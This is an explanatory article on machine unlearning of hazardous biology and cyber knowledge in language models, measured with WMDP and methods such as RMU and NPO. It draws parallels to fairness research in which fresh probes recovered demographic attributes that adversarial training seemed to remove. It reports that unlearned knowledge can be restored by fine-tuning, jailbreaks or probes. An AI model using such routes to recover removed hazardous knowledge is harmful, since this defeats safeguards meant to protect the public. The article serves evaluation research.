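# What Recoverable Demographic Information Implies for Claims of Unlearning Hazardous Knowledge

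## What does it mean to remove information from a model?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some specified knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy law and the right to have personal data deleted. Developers of language models now also want to use it for safety, to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Fairness researchers were already working on a similar problem, which was how to keep a text classifier from carrying information about the writer's race, gender or age. In 2018, researchers trained new classifiers that recovered demographic attributes from models that had seemed to hide them. Since 2024, others have repeatedly restored unlearned knowledge with a little further training. How much the demographic result should lower confidence in an unlearning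 claim depends on what each model was supposed to lose, and from where.

### A text classifier and a language model

A small program might read a short message and predict whether its mood is cheerful or gloomy. It turns each word into a list of numbers, and an *encoder* combines those lists into a single vector of, say, 300 numbers that represents the whole message. A *classifier* then multiplies each of the 300 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the message is cheerful. The *weights* are the multipliers inside the encoder and the classifier. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every message. The *activations*, which researchers also call the representation, are the 300 numbers that the encoder computes for a particular message, so they change with every input.

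To train the program, a developer feeds it messages with known moods and measures its error with a *loss*, a number that is large when the program gave the right answer a low probability. A procedure called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure applied to already trained weights, usually with far less data.

A language model has the same parts on a much larger scale. Zephyr-7B, an open model used for experiments in many unlearning papers, has about seven billion weights arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of activations for each token and passes it to the next layer, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. When the prompt is "The World Health Organization was founded in", the weights turn it into activations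 that make "1948" a probable continuation. The weights contain the year in some form, but the model has no table of facts where someone could simply look it up and delete it.

### Why anyone wants the information gone

Suppose a firm reuses the mood encoder to help sort job applications. Nobody has given the encoder anyone's gender, but men and women differ on average in the words they use, and an encoder that picks up word choice will pick up some of that difference. Deleting the gender field from the form therefore does little. Fairness researchers instead tried to remove the protected attribute $z$ from the activations, because if the vector $h$ is statistically independent of $z$, then so is every score computed from $h$ alone, whatever the task. They trained the encoder together with an *adversary*, a classifier that learns to predict $z$ from $h$ while the encoder learns to make it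 fail. To check the result, a researcher trains a new classifier, called a *fresh probe*, on the finished encoder's activations. If the probe predicts the attribute better than chance, there is *leakage*.

In AI safety, developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning because an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a properly unlearned model, which has no hazardous knowledge left to release. They also considered filtering the training data, but objected that an attacker could restore the missing material by fine-tuning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that filtering the data and retraining from scratch is too expensive at the size of current datasets.

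Li and colleagues had a fairly narrow setting in mind, in which a company keeps its weights private and runs the unlearning step last, after any fine-tuning by customers and before serving the model. They made no promise about relearning for models with openly released weights. They also accepted that unlearning removes some useful knowledge, since much of what helps someone attack a computer network also helps someone defend it, and suggested that companies could give vetted researchers access to the original model.

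### WMDP and what it stands in for

The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that most of this work relies on. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options, labelled A to D, and the tester counts the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing yields 25%, so a method that has removed the knowledge should lower the score to about that level. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions, and GPT-4 scored 82.2% and 55.3%.

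WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues collected questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, topics close to it, and components of it, then removed any that their experts flagged as sensitive. Some of the remaining questions are only distantly related to weapons. For example, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) reproduces a biology question about which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options.

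Some evidence suggests that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the milder public questions to measure knowledge of sensitive facts. It doesn't show that a model that does well on multiple-choice questions can also carry out a long laboratory procedure, and Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. They also take a low score as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing. This is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much less safe after unlearning, because a model whose internal computation has been scrambled on biology questions will also score 25%, even if its weights still hold the knowledge.

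In unlearning, the *forget set* is the data whose knowledge should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data whose knowledge should stay. When the two sets together make up the whole training set, success can be defined exactly. The unlearned model should behave like a *never-exposed model*, one trained from scratch on only the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the problem this way in *Negative Preference Optimization*, and add that training such a model is often infeasible.

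Hazardous knowledge is harder to trace to its sources, and nobody has a full list of the passages from which Zephyr-7B learned virology. Li and colleagues assembled a substitute, the forget text, from the PubMed papers behind the biology questions and GitHub passages on offensive hacking. They left out the questions because they wanted methods that would generalise from samples to a whole field. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a later unlearning method, checked how well the forget text covers the test by searching it for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. So deleting the forget text from a model's training data would not bring its score down to chance. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to test the removal of a particular corpus, but it is closer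 to the intended difficulty if the aim is to remove a whole field.

### How three methods unlearn

The methods that set the pattern for this work date from 2024 or shortly before. Gradient difference is the simplest. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on the biographies of 200 invented authors, credits it to work from 2022. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The ordinary training loss on that text is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Gradient difference takes a passage from the forget set and one from the retain set, computes this loss on both, and then changes the weights so that the loss goes up on the forget passage and down on the retain passage. As a single quantity to minimise:

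$$L_{GD} = -L_{forget} + \alpha \, L_{retain}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the method gives to protecting the retained knowledge. With $\alpha = 0$, only the forget term is left, and the method is *gradient ascent*, which is ordinary training with the direction of each update reversed.

The problem with gradient ascent is that the loss it maximizes, $-\log \pi$, has no upper limit. The loss is about 4.6 when the forget text has a probability of 1%, about 6.9 at 0.1%, and rises by another 2.3 with every further division by ten. Training can therefore keep increasing the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, an example that has already been unlearned keeps changing the weights as strongly as before. When they ran gradient ascent by itself on a language model, general performance soon dropped to zero and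 the answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, puts a brake on the push. It borrows from a method of training on human preferences, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse one, here the forget text. The developer first freezes a copy of the original model, $\pi_{ref}$. For each forget text NPO then compares the current probability with the original one:

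$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{forget}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

At the start, when the ratio is 1, the push on the weights is as strong as in gradient ascent, and it fades as the ratio falls. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value gets about 2% of the initial push, and the loss can never go below zero. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the push stops fading and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They add a retain loss here too, and with it they got reasonable results on *TOFU* when forgetting half the authors, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

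Gradient difference and NPO both act on outputs. Their forget terms reward a lower probability for certain texts and contain nothing about how the model gets there. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, goes for the activations. The developer picks an early layer, number 7 in the case of Zephyr-7B, freezes a copy of the model, and draws one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ that stays fixed throughout. On hazardous text, training pulls the activations at that layer towards a long vector in this meaningless direction:

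$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{updated}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $c$ sets the length of the target. On harmless text, a second term of the same form penalises any distance between the new activations and those of the frozen copy. The full loss is $L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. An earlier version of the method pushed the activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then noticed that the direction made no difference, and that the method worked because the activations became too large for the later layers to process.

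RMU did well by its own measure. Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model lost much more on the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material, dropping from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is about chance, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. RMU seems to react to the topic of a text more than to particular dangerous facts. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that a change to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

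*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) still uses two of these methods, gradient difference and NPO, as baselines. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) also uses gradient difference, in the form of gradient ascent with a retain term, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies representation misdirection. The same test bed is also still in use, as *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) measures forgetting with WMDP on Zephyr-7B.

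### Three claims in one word

When a developer reports that a model has "unlearned" something, the word can mean at least three things. These are easier to separate using a harmless fact, and Deeb and Roger give a good example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and someone who didn't know this could hardly work out that it wasn't founded in 1949.

The weakest claim of removal is that the model does not answer. This would be true of a model fine-tuned to reply "I'm not sure" to every question about when an organisation was founded, but its activations might still contain the year. To find out, a researcher could run the model on questions about several hundred organisations, train a new probe on half of them to pick the right year from the activations, and test it on the other half. If the probe beats chance on that second half, the activations still contain information about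 the year, and the model has only stopped stating it.

A stronger claim is that nobody can read the knowledge from the activations. Suppose the developer applies RMU to texts about founding years. The early layers now turn any question about a founding year into noise, nothing in the higher layers varies with the correct year, and the probe scores at chance. But most of the weights are unchanged. If the higher layers helped recall 1948, they can still do so for any input that reaches them intact. Deeb and Roger make the same point about real RMU models, noting that probes on them fail to reach high accuracy but jailbreaks still work. A probing result also holds only for the prompts and the kind of probe that the researcher tried. A linear probe can miss a year that the model encodes nonlinearly.

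Strongest is the claim that the knowledge is not in the weights. Deeb and Roger define it by imagining that the fact had been otherwise. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949, the training data had said so, and the developer had trained and unlearned in the same way. If unlearning truly removes the year, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from the ones we have. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then the condition is

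$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that meets this condition may still say "1948" now and then. Offered 1948 and 1949, it will be right half the time by luck. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions of this kind, where general knowledge is practically no help. With many other facts it does help: anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

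A model computes its activations from its weights and the prompt, and its answer from its activations, so a year that is in neither the weights nor the prompt can't appear in the activations or the answer except by chance. But a year missing from the answer may still be in the activations or the weights, and one missing from the activations may still be in the weights. Researchers don't always specify which kind of removal they are claiming. Feng and colleagues point out that some papers call a model unlearned if it is equivalent to one trained without the forget set, and others if it has merely learned to refuse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, similarly distinguishes behavioural suppression, attenuation in the representation, and true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set.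 None of the families of methods it reviewed achieved true forgetting.

Fairness researchers wanted to establish the middle claim, that nobody can read the attribute from the activations. This was the right claim for their purposes because the information comes from the input. A mood classifier's weights hold no record of whether the author of a new message is a man or a woman. The evidence is in the message, and the encoder may or may not preserve it in the activations. By contrast, a question about when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't contain the year, so a model that answers correctly must get it from its weights.

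## How did demographic information survive a removal that looked complete?

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this claim on Twitter messages in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They were concerned about systems that rate credit, price insurance or screen job applicants, but they knew of no public dataset for such a system that also gave each writer's demographic group, so they used two harmless tasks instead. For the sentiment task, they collected tweets with happy or unhappy emojis, deleted the emojis, and trained a classifier to predict which kind each tweet had contained. For the mention task, they deleted the names of other users from tweets and trained a classifier to predict which tweets had contained one.

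The race labels came from DIAL, an existing corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose creators had estimated each writer's race from the writer's location and the words of the tweet. The experiments used only estimates with a confidence above 80%. Because the labels depend partly on wording, the paper calls this an extreme case, in which the language is very predictive of the attribute. The gender and age labels (18 to 34, or 35 and over) came from PAN16, an existing collection of up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people, whose labels annotators took from LinkedIn profiles. The experiments used about 160,000 tweets from each collection for training and another 10,000 for testing. The sets were balanced so that random guessing gets 50% and knowing a tweet's sentiment doesn't help predict the writer's race.

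Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector of 300 numbers after each word. The final vector represents the tweet. Before trying to remove any demographic information, they trained an encoder on sentiment alone, then trained a fresh probe to predict race from its vectors. The probe was 64.5% accurate, although race did not help predict the sentiment labels. When they skewed the training data so that each sentiment class came mostly from one group, as often happens in real data, the probe's accuracy rose to 73.5%.

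### Training against an adversary

They then added an adversary. Let $h(x)$ be the encoder's vector for the tweet $x$, $c$ the sentiment classifier, $y$ the correct sentiment and $z$ the race label. The adversary minimises its loss, $L(adv(h(x)), z)$, while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimise

$$L(c(h(x)), y) - L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

The minus sign means that the encoder gains when the adversary does worse.

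A *gradient reversal* layer between the encoder and the adversary lets ordinary training update both at once. The layer passes the encoder's vector to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by $-\lambda$. The adversary's weights therefore move to lower its loss, while the encoder's weights move to raise it. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adversary influences the encoder.

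During training, the removal appeared to work. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and fluctuated there for the rest of training, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, which they call the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets. They describe this as the worst possible scenario for the attacker, because it had to learn from the vectors that adversarial training had tried to clean. It still predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. With 10,000 test tweets, chance alone would rarely move the score by more than one percentage point.

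They found the same gap for every pair of task and attribute they tried. In each case the adversary ended up at about 50%.

| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
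| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the leakage of race from the sentiment encoder by more than half, measured as accuracy above 50%. It cut the leakage of gender and age by only about a fifth or less, and the adversary's score did not reflect the difference. A 56% accurate guess is weak evidence about any one writer. The result still matters because the usual evidence of success, the adversary's accuracy, was consistent with a separate classifier scoring anywhere from 56% to 63%. Elazar and Goldberg point out that an earlier paper on private text representations had reported only the adversary's accuracy, without checking it against a separate classifier.

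The leakage was larger on new text. When the researchers ran the race attack on the sentiment encoder with 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. They had expected this, and it makes sense, since the encoder had been trained to hide race only in its own training tweets.

### Why the adversary missed it

The adversary's accuracy can mislead because it measures one classifier at one moment, while the encoder is still changing in response to it. To take an extreme case, suppose one of the 300 numbers the encoder outputs is +1 for every tweet labelled Black and −1 for every tweet labelled white. The adversary soon learns to use that number. A few updates later the encoder has swapped the signs, and the adversary is wrong about almost every tweet until it relearns them. Then the encoder swaps them again. The adversary's accuracy averages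 around 50%, yet a classifier trained after the encoder stops changing could predict the label perfectly from that number.

Real training is messier than this, and Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation directly. They tried resetting the adversary's weights every few passes, and training the adversary first, before its signal reached the encoder. Neither did better than their other methods, so a lagging adversary may not fully explain why the information survived.

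*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that its adversarial method converges without leaking the attribute, but the proof assumes an adversary that predicts the attribute as accurately as possible. The 2018 adversary clearly fell short of this, since a classifier of the same design did better on the same vectors. The 2021 paper uses BERT, a much larger pretrained encoder, and checks the result with separately trained probes. It reports that the probes recovered the attribute at close to chance on eight datasets, including the tweets, so the 2018 failure doesn't mean that adversarial removal must always leave this much demographic information behind.

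A natural response to the 2018 result is to use a stronger adversary, and Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways of making one. First, they enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary reduced leakage more than the original did. For age, 500 units cut leakage to 54.3%, but 5,000 units gave 60.2%, which is worse than using no adversary.

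Raising $\lambda$ to 5 gave the best result for age, 53.2%, but lowered accuracy on the mention task from 72.5% to 69.0%. At the same value, the sentiment classifier never got above 50%. At $\lambda = 3$, the sentiment encoder leaked race at 60.2%, more than at the standard setting, even though the adversary's own accuracy was within about 0.1 points of chance. A developer who chose settings by the adversary's accuracy would therefore have had good reason to choose $\lambda = 3$.

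The third approach trained against several adversaries at once, each with a different random starting point so that they might find different traces of the attribute. Five adversaries reduced race leakage to 54.8%, the best result for that pair, but two gave 57.4%, worse than with one adversary. Training also became unstable. With five adversaries, the sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. Combining the approaches didn't reduce leakage further. No setting worked well for every attribute, and none stopped the leakage completely.

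### What the attacker was reading

Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an encoder with high leakage and one with low leakage to see which part was responsible. Each encoder has a table of word vectors and an LSTM that combines them. The high-leakage LSTM with the low-leakage word vectors gave 67.8%, and the reverse pairing gave 59.3%, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined the words.

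The word vectors still contributed, and they are easier to inspect. The two researchers repeated the adversarial training ten times, trained an attacker on each encoder, and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. They found 776 among the 10,000 test tweets, compared with about 100 expected from random guessing. Many of the 776 contained less obvious signs of dialect, including unusual spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand" and phrasings such as "Going over Bae house".

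Rare words might be part of the reason. Adversarial training has few chances to adjust the vector of a word that appears only a few times in the training data, so that vector may stay tied to one demographic group. Words in tweets that the attackers reliably classified correctly were rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and the difference was highly significant. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that rarity caused the leakage, and rarity could account only for the smaller share that came through the word vectors.

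Overfitting could have explained the result if the encoder and adversary had removed all the demographic information from the training tweets but failed to generalise to the test tweets. In that case, an attacker trained on 90% of the training tweets should score about 50% on the remaining 10%. Instead, the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was still present even in the tweets on which the adversary had trained.

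### The same failure with a fixed measure

One might blame all this on the difficulty of training two networks against each other. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar failure in methods with a much simpler target. They studied word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary a single fixed vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Earlier researchers had defined the gender bias of a word $w$ as its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

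$$\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

They then built debiasing methods around this number. One method takes finished embeddings and sets the projection to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "brother". Another, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop. Both greatly reduced the bias as defined.

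Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original embeddings, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. For the first method, the groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, the match was 85.6%, compared with 100% before debiasing.

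They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after GN-GloVe. Before debiasing, its accuracy was about 98% and 99%. All 5,000 words were strongly biased to begin with, so the result doesn't show that gender is this easy to recover for an average word.

The word "nurse" shows how the information survived. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because debiasing left most distances between words nearly unchanged. The projection on one direction was a good measure of gender as long as nobody optimised against it. Debiasing set that projection to zero, which left most of the gender information in place. The method used no adversary that had to keep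 up with a changing encoder, so unstable training can't explain the result.

### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar himself co-authored, made the strongest challenge to the 2018 experiment. It objected that an attacker picks up any correlation it can find, including ones that exist only in one dataset. The phrase "as a mother" is a clue to gender almost anywhere, but "bling" might point to one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Other correlations arise only by chance in a finite sample.

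They repeated the experiments on gender and age, using the mention task and the PAN16 tweets. They tested the attackers on 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers still beat chance, with 53.5% accuracy for age and 53.7% for gender. When the same attackers were applied to other text, their accuracy for gender was 52.6% on tweets from 100 other people whom the researchers had labelled themselves, and 50.7% on another Twitter collection. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, the attackers mostly scored around 50%, apart from 55.1% for age on blogs.

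The attacker for the encoder trained with no adversary did no better on other collections. It predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on the held-back PAN16 tweets, but only 50% to 51% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 raters the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently. The raters could not reliably tell which were by men and which by women. The researchers concluded that the correlations were specific to the PAN16 sample and would not bias the model's decisions about new people.

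This is a serious problem for the gender and age results if the question is whether such a classifier would treat men and women differently once in use. It matters less for the 59.7% figure, which concerns race in the DIAL tweets, an attribute and a collection that Barrett and colleagues did not retest. The adversarial training had not used those 166,000 tweets, so the leakage was not limited to tweets on which the encoder had trained. But they came from the same corpus, and their race labels depended partly on the words in them. Nobody has shown that the same attacker would work on tweets from another source with race labels obtained in another way, so the result may still depend partly on this collection.

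In the retest, Barrett and colleagues trained their attackers on PAN16 and applied them unchanged to other collections. An attacker with some labelled examples from a new collection could train a new probe there, and might find correlations the old one never learned. Low accuracy on the new collections shows that the correlations the old probe learned don't carry over, but the new vectors may still contain information about gender.

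The methodological warning still holds, because the adversary's score failed to reveal information that remained after training. The adversary was supposed to remove whatever predicted the attribute in its own data, but a classifier of the same design later found predictive information there, whether that information reflects gender in general or the habits of a few hundred Twitter users. Barrett and colleagues accept this and describe their results as "orthogonal to the main contribution" of the 2018 paper. They argue that a fresh probe also needs testing on new samples before anyone draws conclusions about bias in use.

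### Erasing sex from chest X-rays

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and sometimes unstable to train. They add that with existing nonlinear methods, it is unclear whether an attribute has been removed or only made harder to recover.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly that removing all demographic information is a poor goal for fairness. If a disease is more common in one group, forcing the representations of both groups to look alike makes the classifier less accurate and can give the groups different error rates. To test this on medical images, the researchers needed a method that actually removed the information, and they found that most well-known methods did not.

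They worked with CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tried to hide the patient's recorded sex from networks that detect disease. They scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen X-ray of a man above a randomly chosen X-ray of a woman, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before any attempt at removal, probes scored about 0.96 to 0.98. They then tried gradient reversal, the method used in the 2018 experiment, in a standard version and in one that compares only patients with the same diagnosis. Across eight adversary strengths and five random starting points, probes still recovered sex, typically scoring about 0.95. Removal failed far more severely here than in the tweets, where the adversary had at least removed part of the signal.

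Next they compared 51 configurations of many methods on one task, the detection of edema, or fluid in the lungs. They ran each configuration only once and warn that the results don't show general limits of the methods. To pass, a configuration had to bring the probes close to chance. The easiest way to do this is to give the same output for every image, which hides sex perfectly and detects no disease. The other passes mostly had a catch as well:

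- Two methods, MMD and HSIC, add a penalty during training for statistical differences between the sexes. Each passed in one of five settings, the one with a two-dimensional representation. The AUROC for detecting edema was below 0.82 in all ten settings, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary network.
- Obliviator, a method that targets nonlinear dependence directly, passed in all three settings, but edema detection fell to about 0.75.
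- An ensemble of adversaries passed the final test in its strongest setting, after missing the criterion on the development data.
- A method that adds random noise to the representation passed in all three settings when the probe saw one noisy sample per image. It failed when the researchers probed the average or released several samples of the same image.
- Six further passes came from methods that change only the final score. One of the two versions also passed when the researchers released repeated scores, but the network's internal activations stayed as they were.

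The last item would not meet Elazar and Goldberg's standard, because anyone with access to the activations could still read the patient's sex from them.

Whether the information looked removed depended as much on the probe as on the removal method. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If the activations for women cluster around a central point and those for men form a ring around it, no weighted sum separates the two groups, but a probe that measures distance from the centre does so easily. A removal method can therefore defeat every linear probe, sometimes provably, and still leave the attribute easy for a nonlinear probe to recover.

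Parikh and colleagues first tried LEACE, which is designed to block only linear probes. The patient's sex could still be recovered with an AUROC of 0.96, the same as with no removal. They then tried a stronger variant, which passes the activations through random nonlinear functions before applying LEACE. Linear probes on the output scored near chance, but nonlinear probes on the same output recovered sex with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91.

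## What do the demographic results predict for unlearning?

Unlearning researchers have already noticed the parallel. In its review of earlier work, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites Gonen and Goldberg's word-embedding result as a precedent showing why removal methods need careful evaluation. The two fields correspond roughly as follows.

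| Role | Hiding demographic attributes | Unlearning hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What should go | The writer's race, gender or age | Knowledge sampled by the forget set |
| What should stay | Accuracy on the main task | General ability, measured by MMLU and similar tests |
| What training works against | The adversary | The unlearning loss on the forget text |
| Evidence of success | The adversary's accuracy | The WMDP score |
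| Chance | 50%, with two balanced groups | 25%, with four options |
| Later check | A fresh probe | A later attack, by new prompts, probes or fine-tuning |

The two cases match least closely in the third and fourth rows. The 2018 experiment used the same adversary to train the encoder and to show that the training had worked. Unlearning methods instead train on forget text, and Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of that text. A benchmark outside the training loss should be harder to satisfy by accident. But a developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest WMDP score is still optimizing against the benchmark, though less directly than gradient descent would.

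A score below chance is no better evidence of unlearning than a score at chance. With two groups, a classifier that is right 40% of the time is as useful to an attacker as one that is right 60% of the time, because the attacker can reverse its answers. Similarly, a model that scores far below 25% on WMDP must still distinguish the correct option in some way to avoid it so often.

### The tested attacker and the best attacker

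Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute *guarded* if nobody can train a classifier to predict it from the activations better than chance. Łucki and colleagues use a similar standard for unlearning, which they count as unsuccessful if any method recovers significant accuracy, either with the weights unchanged or after training on data with little or no relation to the target knowledge. Both standards cover every possible attacker, so a single success refutes a claim of removal, but a developer can test only a few attackers.

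Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attackers that someone could feasibly build, and $acc(a)$ the accuracy of attacker $a$ on new examples. The developer's blind spot is then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} acc(a) - acc(a_{tested})$$

Training lowers the second term, but it lowers the first only if whatever stops the tested attacker also stops the others. For example, a model can score 25% on WMDP because it can no longer connect its stored knowledge to the answer letters A to D.

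An adversary can do no better than chance on an encoding from which another classifier recovers gender perfectly. Suppose an encoder turns each message into two numbers, each either +1 or −1. For men the two numbers are always equal, and are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) equally often. For women they always differ, with both orders equally common. The adversary computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and converts it into a probability that the writer is a man. Any non-zero weight raises its average loss, so training takes the weights to zero and the adversary gives 50% for everyone. Its output then no longer depends on the encoder's numbers, so it gives the encoder no signal to change. A second classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets +1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

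Even a weighted sum could have done better than the adversary. A rule that predicts "man" only when the two numbers add up to more than 1 is right in three cases out of four. Training doesn't find this rule because it minimises the loss rather than the number of mistakes. So the tested attacker scores 50%, the best attacker of the same kind 75%, and the best attacker of any kind 100%.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, give the general form of this argument. For two equally common groups, they show that no attacker can be more accurate than

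$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the statistical distance between the groups' activations. To find it, take every possible yes-or-no rule, compare how often the rule gives "yes" in each group, and keep the largest difference. Identical groups have $\Delta = 0$ and the limit is 50%. In the two-number example $\Delta = 1$ and the limit is 100%. A developer who wants to hide the attribute needs $\Delta$ to be small, but any one adversary supplies only a lower bound on it, and adversarial training minimises that lower bound.

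They also give two reasons why the gap appears in practice. The joint training of encoder and adversary usually doesn't reach its optimum, and even a perfect adversary of one kind leaves other kinds untested. On UCI Adult, a standard fairness dataset, classifiers of the kind used in training scored 50.00% against a method called MaxEnt-ARL, but an attacker who added a simple preprocessing step scored 85.18%.

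Balunović and colleagues propose an encoder whose output distribution they can calculate, which lets them work out the best attacker directly. On the same data, they computed a ceiling of 61.12% for any attacker, and the one they trained reached 59.56%. Accuracy on the main task was about 1.5 points lower than with the adversarial methods. The calculation needs a good estimate of how the inputs are distributed in each group, and they warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data. A language model's activations are very high-dimensional. The later *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines the optimal adversary exactly, but its tests use an approximation trained by ordinary gradient methods.

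*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) shows that erasing gender from word embeddings against even a powerful classifier may not hide it from others. The paper used kernels, which are measures of similarity between vectors that let a classifier draw curved boundaries of a particular family of shapes. Before erasure, every kernel classifier tested could tell male-biased from female-biased words with over 99% accuracy. After erasure against a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but one with different polynomial settings scored 98%. A small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure, and combining several kernels gave no better protection.

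### What success and failure prove

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why a successful attack counts for so much more than a failed one. No calculation on a set of numbers can produce information about something that the numbers did not already contain. In symbols, with $z$ for the attribute, $h$ for the activations and $f$ for any calculation at all,

$$I(z; f(h)) \le I(z; h)$$

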